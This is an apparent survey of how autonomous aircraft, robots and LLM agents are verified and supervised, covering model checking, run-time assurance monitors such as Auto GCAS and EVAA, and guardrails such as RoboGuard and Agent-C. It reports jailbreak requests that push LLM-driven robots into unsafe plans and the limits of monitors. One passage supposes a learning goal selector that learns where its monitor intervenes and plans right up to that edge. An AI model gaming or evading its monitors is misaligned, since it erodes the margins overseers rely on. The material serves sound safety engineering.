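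*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how Ethan chooses between plans. Ethan's designers assume that earlier testing or verification has made its behaviour acceptable in normal circumstances. In an emergency, an underlying planner proposes new plans and labels each with the collisions it might cause and the Rules of the Air it would break, and Ethan compares them. The researchers used model checking to show that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only when all the other options are worse according to the policy.

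The policy is a list of principles ranked by seriousness. Ethan favours plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. But one plan might break a single serious principle while another breaks two minor ones. The ranking of principles doesn't settle which of these plans is better, so the designers also need a rule for comparing whole plans, such as comparing their most serious violations first.

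*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. It can reach one or more of three sites: an empty field, a public road and a field with overhead power lines. This gives seven possible sets of options, and a model checker can check every one. The researchers confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available.

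This check is useful because a ranking that looks sensible may lead to an unwanted choice in some combination of circumstances. It can't show that the ranking is morally right, which remains a human judgement. It also relies on the planner's labels, so if the planner labels a field as empty when people are picnicking there, Ethan will choose that field and the proof will still hold.

### A co-pilot that learns

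In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes how Collins Aerospace and NASA applied similar methods to an automated co-pilot. The team wrote the co-pilot in Soar, an architecture for agents that choose their actions by if-then rules and can learn from experience. They tested it on a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft in two scenarios. In one, a sensor became unreliable, and in the other, the crew had to abort a landing.

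The team built a program that translates Soar agents into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and used nuXmv to verify the co-pilot's requirements. The translation let them use an existing model checker, but the proof is about the translated version, so a mistake in the translator could hide an error in the agent. They also modelled the human pilot's role and analysed faults such as a slow response, which a proof about the software alone would miss.

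They then gave the co-pilot the ability to learn how early the pilot wants to be warned about a possibly unreliable sensor, and proved that the resulting system met every requirement. So it is possible to prove requirements for an agent that learns, at least when what it learns is this limited. The team has to repeat the proof each time the pilot's preference changes, unless it covers every warning threshold the co-pilot might learn. Learning a new goal would be a bigger change than adjusting a threshold, and the existing requirements might not cover it.

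### When the agent's beliefs are false

Dennis and colleagues replace the ordinary safety property, □¬bad, with □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In a workshop talk, Fisher explained that this verifies what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

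Their example of a robot searching a grid for survivors shows how a correct program can acquire a false belief. If the robot has no belief that a human is in its current square, and another square is still unchecked, it records the current square as empty and moves on. Once it has recorded every square as empty, it concludes that the whole area is empty. A robot with a dead sensor would follow these rules, find nobody and report the area clear, without ever abandoning anyone it believed was there.

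The form of the property affects whether a check would expose this kind of problem. An aircraft with a dead sensor may have no belief about its separation from other aircraft. It then satisfies □¬B unsafe, which requires that it never believe it is in danger, but fails □B¬unsafe, which requires that it always believe it is safe. Webster and colleagues' 500-foot property has the first, more lenient form.

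Readers can also overlook the word "believe" in a formal property. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can compare them with the system's requirements. One of its example properties is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. An operator could easily read this as a guarantee that the robot will get there.

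Dennis and colleagues accept the limit for two reasons. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with the real world, so a proof that claims to must contain assumptions its users may not see. They also point out that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same information. A person with a broken altimeter can also make a sound decision that ends badly.

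### Testing perception separately

Their answer to the problem of false beliefs is to divide the work. The model checker verifies the decisions, and engineers analyse the sensors and control system by other means. The two results fit together as follows:

1. □B¬bad: the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.
2. □(B¬bad → ¬bad): whenever the agent believes this, it is true.
3. Therefore □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens.

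The conclusion is only as reliable as the second statement, which is about the physical world, so tests can support it but can't prove it. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, note that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Simulation is much faster, but its results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

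Fisher and colleagues propose that the robot also monitor its own parts during operation. It would carry a description of how each component should behave and of the limits within which regulators certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that it is faulty. It might then ignore the sensor, change the mission or notify the operator. A sensor that sends wrong data at the correct rate is harder to detect, though the agent might recognise readings that do not have the expected form.

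When proof, testing and monitoring are combined, each still uses its own model of the robot and its surroundings. Fisher and colleagues call keeping these models consistent an open question. The aircraft study contains a small example of a mismatch. Its explanation of the collision-avoidance property defines an "intruder" as an aircraft on a collision course, but its simulated sensor, which the group describes as a placeholder, reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet. This mismatch would only make the Executive too cautious. If the sensor had used a narrower definition than the proof, the Executive could have flown towards an aircraft the sensor had not reported.

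*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) takes a different approach, arguing that verification has to reflect uncertainty about the environment. It models an unmanned aircraft's decisions and the chances of different outcomes, which it takes from small simulations. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to succeed or fail. This gives an operator an estimate for the whole system, but the estimate applies to an abstract model instead of the actual program, and any error in the simulations will affect it.

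### Dropping goals that lack approval

A proof made before deployment covers only the program as it was then. An agent that learns new rules may form goals its designers never considered, and a check that takes hours is too slow to repeat each time the agent changes. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes that such agents also check themselves while they run.

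Each constraint on her agents has a condition and a reaction, and can also have a time interval and a checking frequency. In one example, an agent has to keep an office between 19 and 21 degrees from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. It checks the temperature every ten minutes and turns to the cheapest energy source if the reading is outside that range. Conditions can also refer to the agent's own goals, so constraints can limit what it tries to achieve.

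One constraint makes the agent drop goals that do not match the designer's intentions or the user's interests. It tests whether the designer specified the goal and whether the user approved it. The printed rule joins the two tests with "or", so the agent drops any goal that fails either test. A more permissive version would drop only goals that fail both.

| Designer specified the goal | User approved the goal | Rule as printed | More permissive rule |
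|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Drop | Keep |
| No | Yes | Drop | Keep |
| No | No | Drop | Drop |

The printed rule limits the agent to goals on the designer's list, even if the user asks for something else. The permissive rule lets the user add goals, but it also lets the agent pursue a built-in goal that the user has refused. A designer who wants the user's decision to be final would need a third version that checks only for the user's approval.

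The printed rule also appears to contain a slip. By Costantini's definition, the agent reacts when a condition fails. The condition here is that the agent *always* has an unapproved goal, so as printed, the rule would make the agent react when it had no such goal. Costantini evidently meant "never" instead of "always".

Even with this rule, the programmer has to write the code that drops a goal in DALI, the language Costantini uses. This code can be complicated for a robot, because a robot carrying a heavy drum, for example, has to deal with the drum when it drops the goal. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) defines precisely what it means for an agent to drop, abort, suspend or resume different types of goal, which would provide a basis for verifying this code.

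Another weakness is that the agent can pursue an unapproved goal until the next check. If it checks its goals every ten minutes, a robot moving at one metre a second could travel 600 metres before dropping the goal. More frequent checks reduce the delay but take more computing time. Costantini also describes rules that can block an action or a goal as soon as the agent attempts it. These would suit goals that could do harm within minutes.

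Her experiments test a constraint that keeps duplicate requests out of a queue, with up to 500 requests. Her implementation was slightly slower than an ordinary program for short queues and faster for long ones, which suggests that run-time constraints can take little computing time. The experiments don't test the goal-dropping rule, so they don't show whether the agent will identify and drop the right goals.

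### Approved goals that do harm together

Costantini's rule checks one goal at a time, so it can miss harm that results from a combination of goals. Suppose a robot operates the two doors of an airlock between a corridor and a workroom full of toxic dust. It keeps the inner door open from 10:02 to 10:18 so that technicians can move equipment, and the outer door open from 10:12 to 10:28 for a delivery. The designer specified both kinds of goal, and the supervisor approved both requests, but both doors are open for six minutes and dust escapes into the corridor.

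| Time | Inner door | Outer door | Goals that lack approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 (check) | Closed | Closed | None |
| 10:10 (check) | Open | Closed | None |
| 10:12 to 10:18 | Open | Open | None |
| 10:20 (check) | Closed | Open | None |

The rule never intervenes because both goals pass its tests. Adding the constraint "never have both doors open" would not be enough if the robot still checked every ten minutes, because the doors are open at the same time only between two checks. Even if the robot checked continuously, it would react only after the outer door had begun to open.

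To prevent the leak, the robot has to apply this constraint before it acts on the second goal, so it needs to know which doors each goal requires to be open and for how long. *R-HTN* describes this as the difference between an immediate and a projected violation. The robot should also be able to postpone a goal instead of dropping it, since both goals can succeed if the delivery waits six minutes.

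The constraint should concern the doors rather than pairs of goals. A list of forbidden pairs would work here, but it would miss cases such as three heaters that together overload a circuit, though any two are safe. Listing every dangerous combination is soon impractical, since 20 goals have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. A constraint on the result covers every dangerous combination without listing any. Costantini has a rule of this kind, which requires that the stock of a shared resource such as water never fall below a threshold, whatever the sequence of deliveries and withdrawals. If a predicted result breaks such a constraint, a search for a minimal incompatible set, like the one in GRAVITAS, could identify which goals to reconsider.

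If the designers know both kinds of goal in advance, they don't have to rely on a run-time rule. They can use AJPF to check that, whatever order the requests come in, the agent never opens one door while it believes the other is open. Costantini leaves to future work which properties designers can prove beforehand and which they have to monitor. For a goal that nobody foresaw, the robot would also need a reliable prediction of how pursuing it would affect the doors, which the user's approval doesn't provide.

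## Run-time assurance in aircraft: a trusted monitor over an untrusted planner

Costantini's agents apply their rules to themselves, so the guarantee depends on the agent's own program. Aircraft engineers often assume instead that the program flying the aircraft might command anything, so they place a separate component between that program and the controls. This component lets commands through while the aircraft can still recover from them, and takes over just before recovery becomes impossible. This approach is called run-time assurance.

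The best-known design, Simplex, has three parts. An advanced controller flies the aircraft. It can be a planner, a neural network or a human pilot, and may be too complex to verify. A much simpler backup controller performs a manoeuvre such as pulling up or circling. A monitor decides at every moment which of the two controls the aircraft. Engineers verify the monitor and usually the backup. The SDP's contingency behaviours, by contrast, are part of the controller that flies the mission. In a goal-reasoning aircraft, the advanced controller would include the component that chooses the goals.

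### The recoverable set

A crash can become unavoidable before a vehicle has broken any rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time, so a monitor that only checked for collisions would act too late.

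The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable set, *R*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of permitted states with a special property: if the backup controller takes over in any of them, every later state is also in *R*. For a car that brakes at a constant rate *a*, a state with speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall is recoverable if

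*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car whose brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second can avoid hitting a wall 10 metres ahead if it is travelling at 10 m/s or less.

The monitor uses this set to determine when to switch controllers. In one algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the state that the advanced controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in *R*, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A vehicle that starts in *R* can never leave it, because at each step either the monitor has checked that the next state is in *R* or the backup keeps the vehicle there.

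This proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller, replace it or give it new kinds of goals without repeating the proof. The SDP, by contrast, needs a new template for each new kind of goal.

The proof assumes that the monitor and the backup run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, and that the monitor's predictions are accurate. Predictions are never exact, so designers shrink *R* by a safety margin.

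They also have to work out what *R* is. Computing it in advance makes each check fast, but for a complicated aircraft they usually find only part of it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticises one common approximation, a fixed ellipsoid, as too conservative for nonlinear systems. With that approximation, the monitor intervenes in some states from which the vehicle could have recovered. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

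### How close to a fence a drone can fly

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone is flying at 20 m/s straight towards a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. The backup controller makes a level turn at 45 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 45°) = 20² / 9.81 ≈ 41 metres

After a quarter of a circle, the drone is flying parallel to the fence, 41 metres closer to it than when the turn began. If there is room to the side, it can keep circling without crossing the fence.

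The monitor also has to allow for delay and position error. If the drone takes half a second to get fully into its turn, it travels another 10 metres. Its position estimate may also be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore act about 56 metres from the fence.

This figure applies only to a head-on approach in still air. The table adds two other cases, with distances in metres.

| Approach | Turn | Delay | Position error | Monitor must act at |
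|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the fence, no wind | 40.8 | 10 | 5 | 55.8 |
| At 30 degrees to the fence, no wind | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Straight at the fence, 5 m/s tailwind | 58.1 | 12.5 | 5 | 75.6 |

A tailwind carries the drone towards the fence while it turns, so a monitor that always intervened 56 metres from the fence could act 20 metres too late. If the drone approached at a shallow angle to the fence, the same monitor would intervene about 40 metres too early. A good switching condition has to depend on heading and wind as well as distance.

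### The fighter jets that pull themselves up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Here the pilot is the advanced controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. For comparison, Fabara, writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports 34 F-16 crashes of this type between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The US Air Force Research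 Laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes.

Earlier warning systems had failed because they depended on the pilot to react. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had put six of them on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

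The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid the ground.

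The system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That total doesn't show how often the system takes over unnecessarily in ordinary flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, so even a low rate would matter.

The "do no harm" and "do not interfere" requirements also limit what Auto GCAS guarantees. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can override it. In earlier tests described by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a 0.3-second override caused the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude. Pilots insisted on some authority over their aircraft, but there is no similar reason to let an unverified goal selector override its monitor.

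### When two monitors disagree

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) extends the idea from one hazard to many. It has separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, obstacles and geofences, and another that finds a place for a forced landing. Hook and Skoog argue in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are easier to verify than one large one. An integrity manager checks whether the system is healthy and its data are consistent.

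When two monitors request different manoeuvres at the same time, an EVAA component called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the most serious consequences. It only follows rules that people have written. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* explains that these rules put human safety first, then preventing damage to property, then the mission. In some circumstances, EVAA may let a drone be destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft.

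Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside, and the only turn that avoids it crosses a geofence. The Moral Compass gives control to the ground monitor, and the drone crosses the fence. This is probably the right choice, but it means the drone is guaranteed to stay inside the fence only if no more serious hazard forces it out.

The drone may cross the fence even when a better manoeuvre exists, because EVAA deals with the most serious hazard first and then the next. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but would cost much more and take longer to develop.

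In the first phase of flight tests, NASA had EVAA resolve conflicts between following waypoints, staying out of a no-fly zone, and avoiding the ground and a 600-foot obstacle. The pandemic stopped the flight tests planned for the later version, so the team used simulators instead. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones, but gives no figures.

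### The ASTM standard and recent flight tests

EVAA also led to a standard. According to Hook and Skoog, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) heard about the work, and a working group at the standards organisation ASTM International wrote the concept down as F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time.

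Aviation normally requires developers to trace software back to its requirements. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that nothing in a learned component's source code can be traced this way. ASTM's F3269 standard moves the burden of assurance from the learned component to the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. ASTM says a safety assessment should determine the level of assurance these parts must meet. Following the standard gives a developer a structured way to present evidence to the aviation authority, but it does not certify the aircraft.

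Several groups have since tested monitors with autonomous software:

- Shield AI, a defence company, is developing a system to the 2021 standard with a company led by Mark Skoog, who previously led EVAA. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes three tests. In June 2025, a ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 gave correct "pull up" alerts. In August, Shield AI's autonomy software planned a route into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened. In November, the team flew four types of encounter with other aircraft, and then a case with traffic on the right and terrain to avoid, in which the aircraft turned left and climbed.
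- In July 2025, 3Laws Robotics and the US Air Force Test Pilot School began extending a monitor called Guardrails from human pilots to AI ones. Aerospace America reports that human pilots had earlier tried and failed to break its geofence, altitude and g-force limits on the X-62 test aircraft. The first phase with an AI pilot took place in simulation.
- In 2026, Reliable Robotics completed FAA-contracted flights of a system that detects other aircraft and guides a remote pilot around them. According to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*, the company passed the data to two committees that write aviation standards.
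- Vigilant Aerospace tested a similar system that sends avoidance commands to a drone's autopilot, as part of a $1 million project described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*.

The August test is closest to the problem of goal reasoning, because the software itself planned the dangerous route. But the account comes from the company, and it omits how many times the team repeated the test and how often the monitor failed. The two 2026 projects tested ways of avoiding other aircraft, not supervision of software that chooses its own goals.

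### A goal that the monitor keeps refusing

A monitor can keep a robot safe while the robot achieves nothing. Suppose the drone's goal selector gives the highest value to photographing a pipe 30 metres inside the fence. The planner sends the drone straight towards the fence, and at 56 metres from it the monitor turns the drone away. Once the drone is heading inwards, the monitor returns control to the planner. The pipe has not been photographed and still has the highest value, so the selector chooses it again. A full circle takes about 13 seconds, so the drone could make more than 40 attempts in ten minutes.

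The drone never crosses the fence, so the safety property holds. It violates only the liveness requirement that it eventually finish its work, which the monitor does not enforce. Discrepancy detection might show that the drone is not at its planned position. But if the selector has no information about the monitor, it could attribute the discrepancy to a gust of wind and try again.

One remedy is to reject the goal earlier. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested monitors at each level of control, including one that checks tasks during mission planning. This avoids the wasted flight, but the selector could still propose the same task indefinitely unless the monitor reports the rejection and the selector takes it into account.

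The report of a refusal has to identify the boundary and the drone's position and heading, so that the planner can try a different approach. Dropping the goal after one refusal would be a mistake, because the drone could photograph the pipe safely by flying parallel to the fence. The selector should drop the goal only when no approach is left.

Treat each combination of a goal and an approach as an option. Two rules for every option remove the loop:

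□(refused → ○blocked)

□(blocked → ¬chosen)

When the monitor refuses an option, that option becomes blocked at the next step, and the selector cannot choose it until the reason for the refusal changes, for example because the operator moves the fence. With six goals and three approaches to each, the monitor can refuse at most 18 options before the drone either finds an acceptable one or runs out. If it runs out, it needs a default, such as flying home. The limit of 18 applies only while refused options stay blocked, so the loop would return if every small change in the wind unblocked them.

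EVAA has some of the parts needed to change a mission's goals after a refusal. Hook and Skoog's diagram includes data on boundary violations and a component that re-plans the route in flight, but they do not describe how a refusal could change the goals.

### What to prove about the report

Adding a channel between the monitor and the selector creates new ways for the system to fail. Designers would need to prove the following:

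- The channel cannot weaken the monitor. Information about refusals should flow only from the monitor to the selector, and the monitor should never wait for a reply before acting. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which the run-time assurance ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and the channel has to preserve this kind of independence.
- Every refusal arrives within a fixed time and is matched to the right goal. If the selector has already moved on to a second goal when the report arrives, it might block that one by mistake.
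- Every report corresponds to a real refusal. Otherwise a fault could block the drone's goals one after another.
- The selector cannot choose a blocked option.

Nobody can verify the selector, but the designers can prove the last requirement by putting the list of blocked options in a small filter between the selector and the planner, and verifying the filter instead. The filter should identify options by location and approach, not by name. Otherwise a blocked pipe could pass the filter if the selector output it under a different name.

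Matching each refused command to a goal is also difficult. A monitor that receives only flight commands has no information about which goal they serve, so the unverified planner would have to label them. A wrong label can waste the mission, but it can't send the drone over the fence as long as the monitor doesn't use the labels to decide whether to intervene.

A selector that learns could also come to rely on the monitor. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that a display cue warning pilots of a coming recovery could change how they fly. Similarly, a selector might learn where the monitor intervenes and plan routes right up to that point, leaving no room for errors in the margin.

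### The price of permitting any goal

Run-time assurance places almost no restriction on which goals the drone chooses. The guarantee on execution holds even for a goal that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't cover whether the goal is the right one, so the drone can still use its whole battery photographing the wrong field.

The guarantee covers only the hazards that the designers listed. If they wrote monitors for terrain, aircraft and fences but not for people on the ground, the drone could fly low over a crowded playground without triggering any of them. This matters more for a goal-reasoning robot than for one with a fixed route, because a new goal can take the robot somewhere the designers never considered.

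More monitors and wider margins reduce the risk, but they also rule out some useful work. Suppose the geofence encloses a 500 by 300 metre field, and a simple monitor keeps the drone at least 56 metres from every edge. The drone can then use only 388 by 188 metres, less than half of the field. A monitor that accounts for heading and wind would let the drone use much of the rest, but its switching condition would be harder to verify.

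The designers of Auto GCAS had to take unnecessary interventions seriously because pilots complained about them. A drone has no pilot to complain, so an overcautious monitor could block useful goals for years before anyone noticed. To detect this, the drone's operators would have to record every intervention and check how many were necessary.

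## Robots directed by language models: rules for the tasks they propose

A run-time monitor can check an aircraft's commands using distances and speeds, without information about the goal. Many hazards in a home or an office can't be described by such numbers. For example, whether a robot should fetch a knife depends on who is nearby and what they want it for. Judgements like this are needed more often now that large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, direct some robots. Such a model can turn a request in ordinary words into a plan, or propose a task that nobody requested. Designers have also tried writing limits on what these robots may do in ordinary words, and then looked for ways to enforce them.

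### AutoRT and its robot constitution

Google DeepMind built AutoRT to collect varied training data for robots. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AutoRT* as, to their knowledge, the first system in which robots controlled by a language model drove around real buildings, proposed their own goals and acted on them. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. At the peak, more than 20 robots worked at once.

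Each robot had a camera, one arm and a mobile base. It drove to a place with some objects in view, and AutoRT then chose a task in four steps:

- A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, described the scene and named five objects in it.
- A language model proposed a list of things the robot could do with them.
- A second prompt had a language model review each task. It either rejected the task or assigned it to a remote human operator, a scripted picking program or a learned controller.
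- AutoRT picked one of the accepted tasks at random.

The prompts for proposing and reviewing tasks both contained the "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Some of the rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. A third group describes the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm. An operator could also add guidance, such as asking for gardening tasks. In a test with 75 tasks, adding guidance raised the share of proposals that matched what the operator wanted from 28% to 61%.

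The filter was weak. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these (55%), but also 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks only from 88% to 93%. Human operators refused all 14 bad tasks that got through.

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should not touch, including sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people. They varied whether the constitution appeared in each prompt. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible.

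| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without constitution | Filter with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to produce unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| No rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

Having a model review the tasks did not help without the constitution, so the improvement came from the written rules. But even with the constitution in both prompts, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were unsuitable. The 87% in the top row comes from only 15 tasks, so it is probably not a real advantage over 83%.

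Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. They had one person supervise every three to five mobile robots and added conventional safety controls. The robots' limited skills probably also helped prevent harm. The scripted picking program made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded in only 21% of them. A more capable robot could do much more harm if given a bad goal.

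### RoboGuard: from a general rule to a formula

Later systems kept rules in ordinary language but added an exact check. The best-documented example is RoboGuard, which supervises a robot whose plans come from a language model (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

Suppose a robot in an office building plans to visit the lobby, then a construction area, then a storeroom. RoboGuard handles the plan as follows:

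1. Before the mission, the designers give RoboGuard their general rules and a list of the commands the robot accepts. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. During the mission, the robot builds a map of regions and objects. The map records which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A separate language model reads the rules and the map and writes constraints in linear temporal logic. For the construction area, it might write □¬goto(construction_area), which forbids the robot ever to go there.
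4. RoboGuard turns the constraints into an automaton and runs the planned commands through it. If the automaton accepts the sequence, the robot carries out the plan.
5. If the automaton rejects the plan, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the constraints.

The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's messages, so a user can't prompt it to ignore the rules. The final check resembles the replay of an untrusted plan in GRAVITAS, except that here a language model writes the constraints during the mission.

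Ravichandran and colleagues want RoboGuard to change an unsafe plan as little as possible. In the example, it should remove the construction area and keep the lobby and the storeroom. But when a plan fails, their published algorithm returns only the safety constraints, which are prohibitions and don't direct the robot to the storeroom. For the claim of minimal change, they rely on an earlier synthesis method that their algorithm simplifies.

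RoboGuard's constraints change with the map. In one test, a user told a real robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from approaching them.

### How RoboGuard performed

The researchers tested requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each. They ran every request in three types of simulated environment, which gave 210 trials per type of attack. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both to plan and to write the constraints. The table shows how often the robot carried out an unsafe plan.

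| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed text meant to bypass the model's safety training | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Request that another program refined to bypass it | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Refined request, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The reduction from 92.3% to 2.3% applies to attackers who prepared their requests without access to RoboGuard. Attackers with full access succeeded more than twice as often.

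On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 refined requests, all of which had succeeded without it. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true failure rate were 5%, 35 trials would still produce no failures about one time in six.

RoboGuard also let the robot complete all of its safe tasks, such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding a lost computer. None of these tasks involved an object that could serve as a weapon, so the tests don't show whether RoboGuard would let the robot find a hammer for a carpenter.

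*RoboSafe* (2025) also covers hazards that develop over several actions. It reports that agents with its guardrail did more than three times as well on these hazards as agents without one.

### Watching the robot while it acts

A plan that is safe when the robot starts can become unsafe when somebody walks into the room. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes runtime governance, in which a layer of software supervises the robot before and during each action.

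The language model can only request "capability packages", such as grasping an object, and cannot command the motors directly. Each package comes with a declaration of the conditions and permissions it requires, its level of risk and whether the robot can undo the action. The layer checks each request against this declaration and the rules for the current environment, then allows, modifies or denies it, or refers it to a person.

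In the researchers' example, a robot fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. The layer permits the grasp but reduces its force and speed. When a person comes close, the layer pauses the robot and hands the decision to a human supervisor.

Qin and colleagues prove that the design lets a request reach the robot only if it has passed the checks, whatever goal the model chooses. The proof does not show that the checks stop every unauthorised request, and in simulation 3.8% of unauthorised requests passed.

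The results for monitoring during execution are less informative than they look. The monitor detected 61.3% of violations, but the researchers had preset its chance of detecting each one at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment. These settings average 60%, so the result mostly reflects them. The team also reports that unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without monitoring. With the same settings, if the monitor gets a second chance to detect each violation, unsafe actions would be expected to continue in about 21% of cases.

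The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people who came too close to the robot. The monitor checks for this only in environments its designers have marked as shared with people, so it would miss a visitor who walked into any other area. This is a problem with the design as well as the simulated sensor.

The team reports that its system outperforms AutoRT and RoboGuard, but it compared the system with simplified versions of both that the team had programmed itself. These versions had no monitoring during execution, so they were bound to score zero on detecting violations. The real RoboGuard updates its constraints when a person appears on the map. The study offers a useful design for supervising a robot, but little evidence about how well the design would work on a real robot.

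### Agent-C: constraining the model's output

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which intervenes earlier than runtime governance, while the model is still generating a request. The researchers tested it on software agents for retail and airline customer service, not on robots. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run functions that, for example, look up an order or issue a refund.

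The designers write rules about the order of tool calls and the facts that must hold when the agent makes them. For example, the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model begins a new call, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts and checks whether the call would break a rule, using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate an alternative, with a penalty that makes the rejected version less likely. This repeats until a call complies or Agent-C reaches its retry limit.

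With an openly available model, Agent-C can correct part of a call, such as a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities it needs for this, so with their models it has to regenerate the whole call.

| Model | Conformance to the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
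| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% score means that the agent never made a tool call that broke one of the formal rules. Agent-C blocks any call that fails the check, so a lower score would indicate a fault in the program. Enforcing the rules also slightly increased the number of tasks the agents completed, which is more surprising. Simply blocking calls would probably have stopped some tasks, but Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted way to continue.

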